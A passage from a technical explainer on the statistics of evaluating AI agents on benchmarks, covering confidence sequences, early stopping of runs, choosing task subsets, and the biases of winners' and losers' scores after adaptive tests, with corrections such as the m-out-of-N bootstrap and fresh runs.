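| False positives in a simulated leaderboard, checked for up to 5,000 hands | 10.4% | 0% |

The empirical-Bernstein sequence benefits so little because it has to allow for rare, very large results that haven't occurred yet. If a single result can be anywhere between −B and B, the distance from the centre of the interval to either end is at least

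4B·log(2/α)/t

after t hands, where α is the permitted error. A player can win or lose at most 200 BB in one hand, so B = 200 and the minimum is about 2,950/t. Reaching ±1 BB therefore takes at least 2,950 hands, even if the corrected results are all identical. Without the correction it takes only about a third more.

This formula is cautious, but no interval that assumes only the range of results can safely reach ±1 BB after a few dozen hands. An outcome with a probability of 3/t has about a 5% chance of never occurring in t hands. If it is worth 200 BB, it adds 600/t BB to the true average even when it is missing from the data.

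The asymptotic sequence multiplies the observed standard deviation by a factor that depends only on the number of hands, so it benefits fully from the lower variance. But its guarantee holds only in the limit of many hands, and the corrected tests for ±0.5 BB stopped after a median of just 56.5. The records contain 237 hands in which a player won or lost the full 200 BB. These alone imply a standard deviation of at least 11.5 BB before correction, or about 1.6 BB after a 54-fold reduction in variance. A test with that standard deviation would need about 140 hands. The typical test probably stopped too soon because its sample didn't yet include a rare large result, which would also explain the 12.4% false positives.

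The 74-fold figure also depends on the minimum sample size. Li and colleagues didn't allow the asymptotic sequence to stop before 30 hands, and at ±1 BB most corrected tests probably stopped at 30. With a minimum of 100, the ratio would be closer to 22.

Still, the asymptotic sequence is far safer than an ordinary 95% interval. In the simulated leaderboard, a tester who checked an ordinary interval after every hand and stopped at the first significant result claimed a nonexistent difference in 61% of cases. In Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game, the asymptotic sequence missed the true average in 2.25% of tests with corrected results. The empirical-Bernstein guarantee requires a proven limit on corrected results. Leduc has such a limit, but the full game does not, because a correction can in principle push a result beyond 200 BB. The full game's empirical-Bernstein figures therefore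 describe what happened in these data, without a guarantee.

Pass/fail tasks have a much smaller range of results, but their benchmarks are also much smaller. The paired difference between two agents lies between −1 and 1, so B = 1, and the same formula requires at least 295 tasks for an interval of ±5 points. With GAIA's 165 questions, the interval can't be narrower than ±8.9 points. The luck correction doesn't transfer easily, since nobody knows the probabilities of what might happen while an agent repairs a bug. PULSE's predicted scores are the nearest equivalent, and they saved much less.

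### Ending a run when its outcome is predictable

A tester can also save money by ending individual runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains two models on the step-by-step records of earlier agents on the same benchmark. After every step of a new run, one model estimates the probability that the agent will pass, and the other estimates the probability that it will fail. For example, an agent that keeps making the same edit and getting the same error is likely to fail. When either estimate reaches a set threshold, the tester ends the run and records the predicted result.

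| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar model | 0.90 | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar scaffold | 0.85 | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (use of software tools) | 0.90 | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

A lower threshold saves more steps but leads to more mistakes. At 0.75, the saving on SWE-bench Verified rises to 63% of steps, and the average error rises to 4.1 points. The method also needs a large collection of earlier runs, so it can't help with a new benchmark.

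The rankings hardly changed overall, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But the errors differ from agent to agent and more runs wouldn't remove them, which matters when two agents have similar pass rates. In the TerminalBench test with unfamiliar models, using only the failure predictor lowered the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.5 by 4.6 points in one scaffold and by 1.2 points in another.

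In the example with eight agents, cutting the cost of each run by 26% would let the same budget cover about 3,240 runs instead of 2,400. Uniform allocation would then rank Agents 1 and 2 correctly about 94% of the time instead of 90%. But if the predictions lowered Agent 1's score by just 1 point more than Agent 2's, that figure would fall to about 89%, cancelling the benefit of the extra runs. A developer could use early prediction to eliminate weak agents and let the finalists complete their runs. *EarlyEval* recommends complete runs for published scores.

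### Choosing a smaller set of tasks

Running fewer tasks saves more than shortening each run. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) used ten benchmarks to compare 14 ways of choosing tasks without looking at any agent's results. Their best method for estimating pass rates, category partition, groups tasks by features such as repository and length, then takes one from each group in turn. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running 100 of the 500 tasks gave a pass rate within 0.8 points of the full benchmark's and cost $47 instead of $225.

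Nearly all of that saving comes from running fewer tasks. A random set of 100 cost about $45. Its median error across 13 agents was 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 for category partition. On the programming benchmark USACO, however, category partition was off by 13.8 points and random choice by 4.2. Category partition always picks the same tasks, so its result on each benchmark comes from a single set and may partly reflect luck.

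A tester can rank agents without the tasks that nearly all of them pass or nearly all fail, because those tasks rarely show which agent is better. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed. This cut the number of tasks by 44–70%, and the remaining tasks ranked agents more reliably than random sets of the same size. The SciCode benchmark had only four such tasks, too few for the method to work.

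The tasks that work best for ranking agents give poor estimates of their scores. Asgari and colleagues adapted this rule to pick the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with pass rates nearest 50%, and the median error in estimated scores was 12.6 points. Leaving out tasks that earlier agents failed could also hide the advantage of a much stronger new agent. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark when capabilities change substantially.

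Choosing tasks by price is riskier. Huang tested this on tau-bench by running the cheapest quarter of the tasks first. This used only 11.5% of the full cost, but the coverage rule failed every time. A tester who had to decide anyway was wrong in four of the five comparisons where one agent led by more than 5 points, including both where the lead was more than 10.

### What a replay can and cannot show

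All of these results come from recorded runs or hands, apart from the Leduc simulations. Replaying these records lets a tester try hundreds of task orders and many decision rules without running the agents again, and the data contain the gaps and correlations of real agents. Replays are good for comparing rules but less reliable for predicting how much a rule will save in the next test.

The main reason is that a replay treats the completed table as the truth. Ndzomga notes that most of HAL's benchmarks record only one attempt per task. Their tables therefore can't show how large the run noise is. TerminalBench records five attempts per task, and Asgari and colleagues report that about a third of its agent-task pairs include both passes and failures. This implies run noise between 0.067 and 0.10 per agent, in line with the 0.07 assumed in the earlier example. On a 300-task benchmark, noise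 of that size gives the difference between two agents' scores a standard error of 2.1 to 2.6 points.

If run noise on SWE-bench Lite is similar, a lead of one or two tasks in its complete table is mostly chance. Huang's 0-point threshold still treats the leader as the correct answer, so a partial test that ranks the other agent first counts as wrong even if that agent is better. In other cases the replay overstates the accuracy of partial testing, because the partial test uses runs from the same table and so shares its lucky and unlucky attempts. A replay also repeats any scoring errors in the original records, and its results apply only to the recorded tasks.

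The results also depend on which agents people submitted. Of the 28 pairs among the eight agents in the example, six (21%) are within 5 points of each other. Adding two agents with pass rates of 20% and 10% would bring the total to 45 pairs without adding any close ones, so the share would fall to 13%. The benchmark would seem to need fewer tasks, but choosing between Agents 1 and 2 would be as hard as before. When a developer compares several versions of one agent, however, most pairs are close, and 15% of AppWorld would probably leave most of them unresolved.

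## Why are the scores biased after an adaptive test?

A race produces a winner and a pass rate for every agent. These pass rates are biased, which means that even averaged over many repeats of the whole test, they would differ from the agents' true pass rates. The winner's pass rate tends to be too high and the losers' too low. Each run is a fair sample of what the agent can do, but bias arises because the results determine how many runs each agent gets, when the test ends and which score the developer reports.

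### Two agents and three runs

The smallest possible race has two agents, A and B, and three runs. Both have a true pass rate of 0.5. Each gets one run, and the one with the better result gets the third run. A coin toss breaks a tie.

If A passes its first run, it gets a second run with probability 3/4, because B fails half the time and A wins half of the ties. If A fails, it gets a second run with probability 1/4, because B must also fail and A must win the coin toss. The second run has an expected score of 0.5, so on average it moves A's score halfway towards 0.5.

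| A's first run | Second run? | Probability | A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Yes | 3/8 | 0.75 |
| Pass | No | 1/8 | 1 |
| Fail | Yes | 1/8 | 0.25 |
| Fail | No | 3/8 | 0 |

A survives in half of all tests, and so does B. The expected scores are therefore

- survivor: (3/8 · 0.75 + 1/8 · 0.25)/(1/2) = 0.625
- dropped agent: (1/8 · 1 + 3/8 · 0)/(1/2) = 0.25
- a fixed agent, such as A, whether or not it survives: (0.625 + 0.25)/2 = 0.4375.

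On average, the survivor's score is 12.5 points too high and the dropped agent's is 25 points too low. Averaged over both outcomes, A's score is 6.25 points too low, because a second run usually follows a good start and tends to lower the score, while an agent with a bad start is usually dropped before a second run can raise its score.

Uniform allocation inflates the winner's score even more. Suppose each agent gets two runs and the developer reports the higher score. At least one agent passes both runs with probability 7/16, both agents fail both runs with probability 1/16, and otherwise the higher score is 0.5. The expected reported score is 7/16 + 8/16 · 0.5 = 0.6875, which is 18.75 percentage points above the true pass rate of 0.5.

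The race inflates the survivor's score less because only the first run affects which agent survives. The survivor's first run averages 0.75, but its second averages 0.5 because it comes after the decision. Under uniform allocation, both runs affect the choice, so both are inflated.

The same reasoning applies to larger tests. With 2,400 runs and eight agents, the winner of successive halving finishes with 700 runs. Its pooled score can't be higher than the best of the eight scores that the agents would have had with 700 runs each. If all eight had a true pass rate of 70%, the best of those scores would be about 2.5 points too high on average, compared with 3.8 points for the best of eight scores from 300 runs. For the eight agents in the example, the winner's score is about 0.7 points too high under uniform allocation and between 0.1 and 0.2 points too high under halving. (These figures assume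 that the agents' results are independent.)

This comparison works because the winner's number of runs is known in advance. Stopping a test as soon as an agent looks good can inflate its score much more.

### Sampling, stopping and choosing

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, distinguish three sources of bias.

In *adaptive sampling*, results determine which agent runs next. If good results bring an agent more runs, the expected score of an agent picked before the test is too low, like A's 0.4375.

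*Adaptive stopping* means that results determine when the test ends. Suppose a developer runs one agent until its first pass. Its score is then one divided by the number of runs, and the expected value is

p·log(1/p)/(1 − p),

where p is the true pass rate. An agent with a true pass rate of 50% gets an average score of 69%, and one with a true pass rate of 70% gets 83%.

In *adaptive choosing*, the test results determine which agent's score the developer reports. If two agents with true pass rates of 50% get one run each and the developer reports the better result, the expected reported score is 75%.

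The direction of each bias depends on how a run's result affects its weight in the reported score. If an agent gets N runs, each has a weight of 1/N. Suppose one of its failures had been a pass. Under adaptive sampling, the agent might then get more runs, which would lower the weight of each. Passes therefore count for less than failures, and the score is biased low. Under adaptive stopping, the extra pass might end the test sooner, which would make N smaller. Passes therefore count for more, and the score is biased high. Under adaptive choosing, only the winner's score is reported, and the extra pass might make this agent the winner. That would raise the run's weight from zero to 1/N, so the score is again biased high.

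Most adaptive tests combine these decisions, so the biases can partly cancel. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported score is too high on average if changing a failure to a pass never lowers the weight, and too low if it never raises the weight. If the change can either raise or lower the weight, the theorem doesn't determine the direction of the bias.

A companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019), adds a fourth source of bias, rewinding, in which the tester goes back and reports the score from an earlier point in the test. For example, a developer is rewinding if they report the best score that a prompt reached at any stage of Hyperband.

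### The covariance formula

For a fixed agent, a short formula gives the exact bias. Let N be the agent's number of runs, S its number of passes and M = S/N its observed pass rate. Whenever the tester decides to run the agent, the next result has an expected value of p, whatever happened before. Adding this up over all runs gives Wald's identity,

E[S] = p·E[N],

where E stands for the expected value. Since S = M·N, the definition of covariance gives

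E[S] = E[M]·E[N] + Cov(M, N).

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and dividing by E[N] gives

bias = E[M] − p = −Cov(M, N)/E[N].

In the three-run test, A gets one or two runs with equal probability, so E[N] = 1.5. Its expected number of passes is 0.5 · 1.5 = 0.75, and its expected score is 0.4375. The covariance is 0.75 − 0.4375 · 1.5 = 0.09375, and the bias is −0.09375/1.5 = −0.0625, as before.

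The formula also applies to adaptive stopping. Suppose a developer accepts a prompt as soon as its observed pass rate is above 50% and gives up after two runs. A prompt with a true pass rate of 50% passes its first run half the time and is then accepted with a score of 1. Otherwise it gets a second run, and its score averages 0.25. Its expected score is 0.625, and E[N] is again 1.5. But now the high scores come from the short tests, so the covariance is 0.75 − 0.625 · 1.5 = −0.1875, and the bias is +0.125.

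This kind of screening inflates scores on average, but the rejected prompts in the example have a mean score of 25%, half their true pass rate. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* warns against concluding from the average inflation that rejected prompts are even worse than they look.

Wald's identity also explains how fair runs can produce a biased score. If 1,000 developers repeated the three-run test and pooled all of A's runs, A would pass about 50% of them. The bias appears when we average the developers' separate pass rates, which gives a rate from one run the same weight as a rate from two.

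Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the formula also limits the bias to at most the standard deviation of the score times the standard deviation of N, divided by E[N]. If an agent's number of runs typically varies by 10% from one repetition of the test to the next, the bias can't be more than about a tenth of the score's standard deviation.

Bowden and Trippa derived a similar formula in 2017 for tests with a fixed total number of runs. Shin and colleagues extended it to tests that can stop at any time. The formula remains valid when agents share tasks, as long as the tester decides which agents will attempt a task before seeing any results on it. Otherwise, the tester might give an agent a task that another agent has already failed. Such a task is probably hard, so the agent's expected result on it is below p.

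### Why a negative bias for every agent says little about the winner

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2018), Nie, Tian and colleagues proved that many adaptive methods underestimate every agent on average. The theorem has two conditions. First, all else being equal, a higher observed pass rate never makes the tester less likely to run an agent next. Second, when the tester doesn't run an agent, that agent's results don't affect which other agent it runs instead. The second condition is needed only with three or more agents. Under these conditions, every agent's expected score after any fixed total number of runs is at or below its true pass rate. The two are equal only if the agent's own results don't affect how many times it is run.

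Nie and colleagues explain the result as follows. An agent with a lucky start gets more runs, which bring its score back towards the true rate, while an agent with an unlucky start gets fewer, so its score stays low.

They also calculated the bias for a three-run test in which Agent 1 always wins ties:

- bias of Agent 1 = −½·p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂
- bias of Agent 2 = −½·p₂(1 − p₂)·(1 − p₁).

With true pass rates of 90% and 80%, Agent 1's score is 3.6 points too low and Agent 2's only 0.8, so the better agent is underestimated more. Agent 2 can get the extra run only if Agent 1 fails, which is rare, so its own result seldom matters. (Nie and colleagues state the reverse in their text for pass rates near 100%, but the formulas are correct.)

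The bias can persist even in a long test. In simulations with three agents, the best agent's bias soon approached zero under lil'UCB, a version of UCB with bonuses based on the iterated logarithm. Under a greedy rule, which always runs the current leader, the bias levelled off below zero because the tester sometimes abandons the best agent after a few bad results and never returns to it.

Shin and colleagues objected that the title of this paper could mislead practitioners, because the theorem covers only a fixed agent at a fixed time. A developer normally reports whichever agent won, often after a test that stopped because of the results. Someone who relied on the theorem might think the winner's score tends to be too low, when it is more likely to be too high.

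They proved this for lil'UCB itself. Its sampling rule meets both of Nie and colleagues' conditions, so every agent's score is too low on average after a fixed number of runs. But lil'UCB normally stops when one agent has had a set multiple of all the other agents' runs combined, and names that agent the winner. The winner's score is always biased upward under this rule. Changing one of an agent's failures to a pass can only help it win and reduce the number of runs it needs, so the weight of each run in its score never falls.

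In simulations of lil'UCB, the winner's score was more inflated when the agents were further apart, because the contest was easier and the test ended after fewer runs. The winner's score is also too high on average if the tester runs all agents equally often and stops as soon as the leader is ahead by a set margin. But in simulations of this rule, with the margin set to 70% of the gap between neighbouring agents, the inflation was larger when the agents were closer together.

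### Winners and losers in an elimination race

Nie and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly cover successive halving with more than two agents, because an agent's results affect which other agents run later: if it survives a cut, another has to leave. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* proves separately that halving underestimates every fixed agent on average, although it overestimates whichever agent wins.

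Before a cut, a fixed agent's score is unbiased if all agents have had the same number of runs. The errors of the tests in which it survives must therefore balance those of the tests in which it doesn't. A formula in *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint*, a paper on clinical trials, expresses this as

bias if dropped = −(bias if kept) · P/(1 − P),

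where P is the probability of being kept. In the three-run test, the survivor's first run is 25 points too high on average and P is one half, so the dropped agent's run is 25 points too low.

When P is large, an agent that gets dropped has usually been very unlucky. In the eight-agent example, Agent 2 survives the second cut of successive halving about nine times in ten. Its score after 300 runs is only about 0.4 points too high when it survives, but more than 3 points too low when it is dropped. A developer who later reconsiders it after a drop, perhaps because the winner is too slow, would probably start from an estimate that is too low.

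The winner's inflation also depends on which agent wins. When halving with pooled data correctly selects Agent 1, Agent 1's score is less than 0.1 points too high on average. In the roughly 2% of tests where it selects Agent 2 instead, Agent 2's score is about 3 points too high, because Agent 2 needs good luck to win. The developer can't tell from the scores alone which has happened.

Medical trials show a similar pattern. According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, trials that drop the treatments with the weakest results at an interim analysis overestimate the effects of the treatments that continue and underestimate the effects of those they drop. The size of the bias depends on the true effects and the timing of the selection. Earlier studies of a related design, in which a trial stops early if a treatment shows too little benefit, found little bias in trials that reached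 the final stage, and almost none if the treatment really worked.

When a race drops agents on strong evidence, the stopping rule adds another bias. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* analyses a test that alternates between two agents until one leads by a required margin. Among tests that end with the same winner, the average score difference is exaggerated in that agent's favour, even if the other agent is actually better.

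In the Hoeffding race, Agent 8's true score is 40 points below Agent 1's, and the tester typically drops it after 215 runs. To drop it after only 150, the tester must observe a gap of at least 47 points, so the observed gap is too large whenever Agent 8 is dropped that early.

### How large is the bias under UCB algorithms?

The theorems of Shin and colleagues and of Nie and colleagues give the direction of the bias but not its size. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the size for a family of UCB algorithms. As with UCB-E, the tester always runs the agent with the highest index, which here is

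observed pass rate + f/√n,

where n is the agent's number of runs so far. The factor f controls exploration and grows slowly during the test. In UCB1, it is √(2·log t) after t runs in total.

For a fixed agent in a very long test, the bias divided by the standard error approaches

- −(2σ/f)·(1 − 1/m) if the agent is one of m agents tied for first place
- −2σ/f if the agent is worse than the best.

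Here σ is the standard deviation of a single result, √(p(1 − p)). If one agent is better than all the others, its bias is much smaller than either formula would give and negligible in practice, because that agent gets almost all the runs whatever its latest results are.

When agents are tied, chance differences in their scores keep affecting how many runs each one gets throughout the test. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting bias as comparable to the standard error, ignoring logarithmic factors. For pass/fail results, it is a modest fraction of the standard error. With two agents that each pass 70% of the time, the bias is about 12% of the standard error after 2,400 runs and still about 9% after a million.

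This bias can distort significance tests. With three tied agents, 1,000 runs and a standard deviation of 0.99, a one-sided test that an agent is worse than a stated value has a false-positive rate of 6.8% instead of the intended 5%. With 10,000 runs, the excess shrinks by only about a tenth. The same formula gives about 5.9% for a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum for pass/fail results, but the proof assumes normally distributed results. In a two-sided test, the main errors in the two directions cancel.

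For clearly worse agents, Wang and colleagues find a much smaller bias, proportional to the square of the standard error. But this comparison applies when the agents have the same, very large number of runs, and UCB1 gives a clearly worse agent very few. UCB1 would need about e²⁰⁰ runs in total to give 10,000 to an agent that is 20 percentage points behind. In a test of 2,400 runs, the formula gives a clearly worse agent with a 50% pass rate a bias of about a quarter of its standard error, twice the fraction for the tied leaders. The small number of runs still causes more error in its score than the bias does.

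More exploration reduces the bias because each agent's number of runs then depends less on its latest results. Doubling f halves the bias relative to the standard error but quadruples the regret, which is the number of passes lost by not always running the best agent. The main drawback in a test is that fewer runs are left for the close contenders, since the lost passes have no value in themselves.

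These formulas assume that the pass rates are fixed and the test grows without limit. Wang and colleagues suspect that agents behave as if they were tied when the gap between them is much smaller than f/√t. With UCB1 and 2,400 runs, f/√t is about 8 points, so the 5-point gap between Agents 1 and 2 is too large to count as a tie and too small to make Agent 1 a clear winner.

The results also don't transfer directly to elimination races, because these UCB algorithms are designed to minimise regret. They never drop an agent permanently, and in a long test each agent's number of runs stays close to a predictable value. In successive halving, a single result can determine whether an agent finishes with 300 runs or 700. The theorem also doesn't cover UCB-E, because its exploration factor grows with the square root of the budget and the proof requires slower growth.

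In a race between tied agents, more runs don't shrink the bias relative to the standard error. Suppose two agents with true pass rates of 70% get 100 runs each, and the leader then gets another 100. On average, the leader's final score is about 1.3 points too high and the dropped agent's is 2.6 points too low. An agent picked before the test is equally likely to be either one, so its score is 0.65 points too low on average. The standard error after the first 100 runs is 4.6 points, so these biases are about 28%, 56% and 14% of it. With 10,000 runs in place of each 100, the biases and the standard error are all ten times smaller, so the percentages stay the same.

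## How can the winner's score be reported correctly?

Most public leaderboards are uniform tests, in which every agent attempts every task. The top agent's score is partly due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much luck added to the top score on each of 14 benchmarks. The estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceed 1 point on seven benchmarks.

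| Benchmark | Tasks | Agents | Top score | Estimated inflation (points) | Agents in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (users' questions) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| tau2-bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
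| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |

An inflation of 0.90 points on SWE-bench Verified is larger than seven of the 13 rises in the top score there in 2025. Adding tasks reduces the inflation only slowly. If the leading agents are about equally good, halving it takes four times as many tasks, and Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring it down to half a point.

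The leading tier contains the agents that the benchmark can't clearly separate from the leader. To find it, Xu and colleagues re-rank all agents on thousands of random samples of the tasks and record the range of ranks where each agent lands about 80% of the time. An agent joins the tier if its range and those of all the agents above it have at least one rank in common. The tier's size, 13 agents, depends heavily on these choices. With 95% ranges, it grows to 24. If tasks from the same repository are assumed to vary together, it shrinks to four, but the estimated inflation hardly changes.

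### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

The same random samples provide the score correction. For a benchmark with N tasks, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw m tasks at random with replacement, where m is smaller than N, and keep every agent's result on each task. Xu and colleagues use m = N^0.9, which is 268 for 500 tasks.
2. Score all agents on these tasks and find the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
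4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on N tasks contain less luck than scores on m tasks. Subtract the result from the top score.

The score on the full benchmark serves as the true score, and each sample serves as a test. On SWE-bench Verified, the winner of a sample scored about 1.5 points higher on that sample than on the full benchmark. Step 5 reduces this to 1.12 points for first place. Two agents tie for first, so Xu and colleagues average the corrections for first and second place, which gives 0.90 points.

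An ordinary bootstrap draws N tasks each time, which underestimates the inflation. If two equally good agents happen to score 71% and 69%, the bootstrap treats the 2-point gap as real, and the luckier agent wins too many of the samples. Scores vary more in smaller samples, so an accidental gap has less influence. But if the samples are too small, real gaps also have too little influence. Xu and colleagues simulated two agents on 500 tasks. With a true gap of half a point, the winner's score was 1.2 points too high, and the correction reduced this error to 0.2 points. With a true gap of 10 points, there was almost nothing to correct, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points on average, and 0.82 points when the samples had only 41 tasks.

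Xu and colleagues prove that the method removes the main part of the bias as the benchmark grows, provided that m/N approaches zero. With their choice of m, this ratio is 0.54 for 500 tasks and would fall to 0.01 only with 10²⁰ tasks. The proof also assumes that agents are either exactly equal or clearly different. The support for the method therefore comes mostly from two practical checks.

In the first check, they split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner scored an average of 2.38 points lower on the second half, and the correction reduced the average discrepancy to 0.73 points. The benefit varied a lot between benchmarks. The discrepancy fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 7.8 to 3.2 on LiveBench's instruction tasks. On two benchmarks with a clear leader, the correction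 made the score slightly less accurate.

The second check used 100 simulated leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, for which every agent's true pass rate was known. The correction reduced the average inflation in the winner's score from 1.41 to 0.21 points, while an ordinary bootstrap reduced it only to 0.46. The typical error in the winner's score, counting both overestimates and underestimates, fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because even a perfect bias correction doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 500 tasks.

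The method needs every agent's result on every task, which a race doesn't produce. In successive halving, half of the agents have results on only the first 100 tasks. In some samples, one of these agents would survive the first cut, but there are no results to show how it would have done on later tasks.

A related method does allow early dropping. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) compared settings of learning algorithms in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*. They also repeated the selection on random samples, but scored each sample's winner on the cases left out of that sample, usually about 37% of the total. One version stops testing a setting once it is significantly worse than the leader. This version was typically two to five times faster and still gave accurate estimates, probably because a clearly worse setting would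 rarely win a sample, so its missing results don't matter. Successive halving can't rely on this because it drops agents even when they are only slightly worse.

### Fresh runs for the winner

The simplest remedy after a race is to test the winner again on new tasks and report only the new results. The race determines which agent is retested, but the random error in the new runs is independent of the race. The new score is therefore unbiased, whatever rules the race used to allocate runs and decide when to stop. The developer has to fix the number of new runs in advance and report the score however it turns out. Retesting both finalists and reporting the better score would bring back the winner's curse, because the new results would then be used to select the winner.

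Suppose the developer with eight agents holds back 400 of the 2,400 runs, leaving 2,000 for successive halving. The two finalists then finish with about 583 runs each instead of 700, and the chance of naming Agent 1 falls from about 97.5% to about 96%. If Agent 1 wins, its score from those 400 fresh runs has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the 95% interval extends 4.5 points either way.

In this example, the winner's pooled score from the full race is usually closer to the truth than its score from 400 fresh runs. The pooled score is only 0.1 to 0.2 points too high on average, and with 700 runs its standard error is 1.7 points. Fresh runs are more useful when many agents have similar pass rates. If all eight agents had a true pass rate of 70%, the winner's pooled score would be about 2 points too high, and its typical total error would be about the same as that of the fresh score.

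The bias also depends on which agent wins. When halving wrongly selects Agent 2, its pooled score is about 3 points too high, so subtracting the average bias of 0.1 to 0.2 points would hardly help. A score from 400 fresh runs is unbiased whichever agent wins. Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, distinguish estimates that are unbiased over all possible outcomes of a trial from estimates that are unbiased given a particular outcome, such as the selection of one treatment. The bootstrap correction gives an estimate of the first kind, because Xu and colleagues calculate the correction for a place in the ranking and not for a particular agent.

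### Why the fresh runs need new tasks

A winner may have been lucky in its runs, in its tasks or in both. Running it again on the same tasks corrects only for luck in the runs. In the earlier example, Agent 1's variance of 0.21 consists of 0.07 from run noise and 0.14 from task noise. If each agent had its own random tasks, about two thirds of the inflation in the winner's score would come from tasks that happened to suit it, and repeat runs on those tasks would not remove any of it.

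Repeated runs remove more of the bias when the agents share tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, run noise accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance in the difference between Agent 1's and Agent 2's scores. But the tasks may still be easier than those the agent will get next month. Running Agent 1 ten times on each of 300 tasks, instead of once, would only reduce the standard error of its estimated true pass rate from 2.6 points to 2.2.

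Repeat runs are the right remedy if only performance on the benchmark itself matters. If the score is meant to apply to other tasks too, the developer must set some tasks aside before the race or write new ones afterwards. Small benchmarks have few tasks to spare. Setting aside 65 of GAIA's 165 questions would leave only 100 for the race, and the winner's final score would still be uncertain by about 11 points either way.

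### Intervals that cover all agents at once

The developer can keep the race's score and widen its interval instead of doing fresh runs. If the intervals for all eight agents contain the true pass rates, the winner's interval does too, whichever agent wins. Confidence sequences keep the intervals valid no matter when the race stops. With the iterated-logarithm formula from the Hoeffding race and a permitted error of 5%, the interval for a winner with 700 runs extends 8.7 percentage points either way. An ordinary 95% interval, which doesn't correct for selecting the winner, would extend 3.4 points.

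Successive halving needs a smaller correction because its winner always finishes with 700 runs. Suppose each agent's 700 results were listed before the test, and the race revealed them in order until the agent was eliminated. The winner's list is revealed in full, so its interval can miss the true pass rate only if at least one of the eight full lists has an average too far from that agent's true rate. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the eight lists gives an interval that extends 2.73 standard errors, or 4.7 percentage points, on each side of the winner's score. This is almost as narrow as the interval from 400 fresh runs, and the developer can use all 2,400 runs to find the best agent. The winner's score is still slightly too high on average.

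When several agents are close, the developer may prefer to report a group of possible winners. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows how to construct groups that contain all the best models at every point in the test, with an overall probability of at least, say, 95%. The tiers of Xu and colleagues have no such guarantee. In one version of the method, a model that has left the group can return if its average performance catches up, which is useful for models that change over time. But the method compares the results of all models at every step, so a developer who stops running an agent can't find out that it has improved.

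### Inverse-probability weighting

Another approach is to correct the scores by giving more weight to runs that were unlikely to happen. Suppose the tester chooses the agent for each run at random, with probabilities that depend on the results so far. If an agent has probability e of getting the next run and gets it, its result X counts as X/e. If another agent gets the run, this agent's result counts as zero. Its expected contribution is then

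e·(p/e) + (1 − e)·0 = p,

where p is its true pass rate. This holds whatever the earlier results were, so the average contribution over all runs in the test is an unbiased estimate of p.

The cost is a large increase in variance. Nie and colleagues tested weighting with a rule that runs the current leader 90% of the time and otherwise picks any of the agents at random. With eight agents under this rule, an agent that isn't in the lead has a 1.25% chance of getting the next run, so each of its passes counts 80 times. In their simulations, which had two or five options and between 8 and 40 observations, the weighted estimates had 2.4 to 4 times the mean squared error of plain averages. (The mean squared error combines bias and chance error.)

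Weighting can't correct the scores from an elimination race. A dropped agent has no chance of another run, so it has no later results to weight. The surviving agents are certain to get their scheduled runs, so their weights are all 1 and their scores don't change. For weighting to work, the developer would have to keep giving every agent some chance of a run, even those that are clearly worse. Even then, weighting corrects only the bias from adaptive sampling, and the highest of several weighted scores will still tend to be too high.

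### Correcting for the choices made during the test

Nie and colleagues proposed a different correction, the conditional maximum-likelihood estimator. It estimates the agents' true pass rates as the values that make the observed results most probable given the order in which the agents ran. Ordinary maximum likelihood does the same without conditioning on that order.

In the three-run test from the previous section, suppose A passes, B fails, and A then fails the third run. A's plain score is 50%. The probability of these results is

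p_A·(1 − p_B)·(1 − p_A),

and the probability that A gets the third run, over all possible first results, is

(1 + p_A − p_B)/2.

The conditional likelihood is the first expression divided by the second. It is highest when p_B is 0 and p_A is √2 − 1, so the estimate for A falls from 50% to 41%. The division lowers the estimate because a high pass rate would have made A likely to get the extra run, so getting that run is weaker evidence of how good A is.

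In the simulations, this method left 2% to 18% of the original bias and reduced the mean squared error by 1% to 60%. Nie and colleagues also tried holding out half of the data for estimation, which gave a mean squared error 1% to 35% larger than that of plain averages. But to use the conditional method, a developer has to know the exact allocation rule. The developer also has to add random noise to the agents' scores before each choice, because the calculation works poorly when a tiny difference in scores decides which agent runs next. The method therefore has to be planned before the test and can't be chosen after the race is finished.

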